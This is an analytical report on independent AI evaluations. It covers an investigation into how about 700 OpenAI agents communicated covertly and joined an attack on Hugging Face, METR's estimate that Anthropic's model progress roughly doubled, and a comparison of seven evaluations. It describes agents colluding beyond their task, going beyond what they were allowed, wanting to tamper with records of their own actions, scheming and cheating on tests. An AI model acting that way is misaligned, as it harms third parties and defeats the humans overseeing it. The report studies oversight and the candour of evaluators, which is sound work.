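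The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including some that had recognised it was outside their task. At least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, so the investigation expanded on the company's account more than it contradicted it.

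The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the model behind about 95% of the agents. The missing context matters more than the missing quotations, because readers know in great detail what the agents did but much less about why. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from each other, but the investigators weren't allowed to pursue this.

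The edits to emphasis and tone that followed OpenAI's comments are harder to assess, because readers can't see the earlier drafts and so can't tell whether the edits made the report fairer or only gentler. In 2025 METR had assured readers that Anthropic's review had not changed its tone, but it could not do so this time. Wijk and colleagues explained that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

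A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and decides for itself what to investigate. METR and Redwood lacked that power most.

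OpenAI may also have influenced the report outside the terms of any contract, because the AI agents that did much of the investigators' analysis ran on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have caught it. They might have written a harsher report with a different model or a few more weeks.

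OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, drawing partly on the investigation. The investigators had not seen the account in advance and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI also shut down the main model involved and barred its own researchers from using it, so the investigators could not test it either.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

In May, METR objected that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it, and it later examined this possibility in its most ambitious assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

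METR's main public measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

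METR also published a result that weakens its case. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR could have left this result out if it had wanted to alarm people or flatter Anthropic.

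The exact figure matters because Anthropic has committed to a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

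*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that risk report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

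The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But it left out Anthropic's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, which only people with access to the private report could have known about. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but it let METR reveal the difference between the statement and the report. This is the clearest case so far of an evaluator using inside access to correct what a company told the public.

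Other parts of the assessment are much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

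Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR reported that it saw no such bottleneck. Readers can examine and dispute the benchmark estimates for the past year, but they have to trust METR on the more important question of what could slow progress from here. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

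Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Despite the redactions, she concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold already. In its official review, METR had said only that this was plausible, though it was discussing the models of mid-July, while Cotra was writing about November.

Anthropic had written in a securities filing earlier that week that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's assessment may have hastened this, but the company was clearly already considering it.

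### Weighing the seven evaluations

| Evaluation | Access | Main criticism | What readers could not check | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An early version of the model | It schemed so often that Apollo advised against using it | Whether the repair satisfied Apollo | Published the advice and changed the training |
| METR on GPT-5 (August 2025) | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's checklist answers | Many cases of cheating | Whether OpenAI had refused to approve anything | Released the model |
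| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal review, some staff | Tests might miss hidden bad intentions | Checklist answers | Corrected an answer and revised the report |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report (March 2026) | Unredacted report and private answers | Alignment tests had missed some misbehaviour | Five passages and the private answers | Revised the report |
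| METR on automated research (May 2026) | Unredacted report and a private supplement | The evidence did not support the conclusion | The supplement and some redacted passages | Prepared a revision |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | About 700 agents joined the attack | Most quoted reasoning; how OpenAI trained the model | Shut down the model and published its own account |
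| METR on research acceleration (November 2026) | Eleven weeks on site, extensive internal data | Progress had roughly doubled in speed | Most of the best evidence | Declared its threshold met |

Evaluators do publish adverse findings, even when the company could have blocked publication, but these are mostly criticisms of a model's behaviour or a company's reasoning. Whenever METR gave an overall judgement of catastrophic risk in these reviews, it agreed with the company that the risk was low. It may well have been right, since no catastrophe has happened. But companies care most about the overall verdict, so that is where an evaluator who wants to be invited back has the strongest reason to be generous. Readers can learn more from the objections, and from METR's admission that it sometimes needed outside evidence to agree.

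The best evidence of candour is that some published evaluations contradict the developer. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, misjudged its own training and described its progress too cautiously, and it published all three findings. But these cases all involve one company and one evaluator. Anthropic gave METR detailed written arguments that it could dispute, and no outside tester has published a comparable critique of OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's own case for safety. A less established evaluator that needed the company's approval to publish might not have reported the same things.

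None of these testers has accused a company of forcing them to change a conclusion. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a tester bound by a secrecy agreement might not be free to complain. METR has disclosed that its wish to keep good relationships with companies affected its judgement calls in both the Hugging Face report and the *Frontier Risk Report*, though it stands by its conclusions in each. Companies may therefore influence what evaluators choose to emphasise, which readers can't detect from redactions.

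There is very little to compare these evaluations with. METR's reports without company involvement cover only Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute has published unwelcome findings about American models, but it also depends on developers for early access. Epoch AI's low score for o3 and METR's complaint that it had too little time with the model suggest that outsiders' results can differ from a company's for ordinary reasons, such as different versions or more testing. Nobody appears to have run a proper comparison, in which one team would test a released model under contract, another would test it through an ordinary account, and neither would see the other's draft.

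Later incidents reflect better on the evaluators. METR published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently cheated on 26 June 2026. Twelve days later, copies of that model were among the agents whose attempts to cheat on a test grew into the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also warned in May that AI agents inside the big companies could start small rogue operations. METR did not predict that hundreds of agents would work together. Most of those agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before release would not have covered that model.

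The incident also raises the question of what companies tell their evaluators, since even a completely candid evaluator can mislead the public if the company has not been candid with them. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, a month before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether OpenAI had noticed by then, or whether it told METR.
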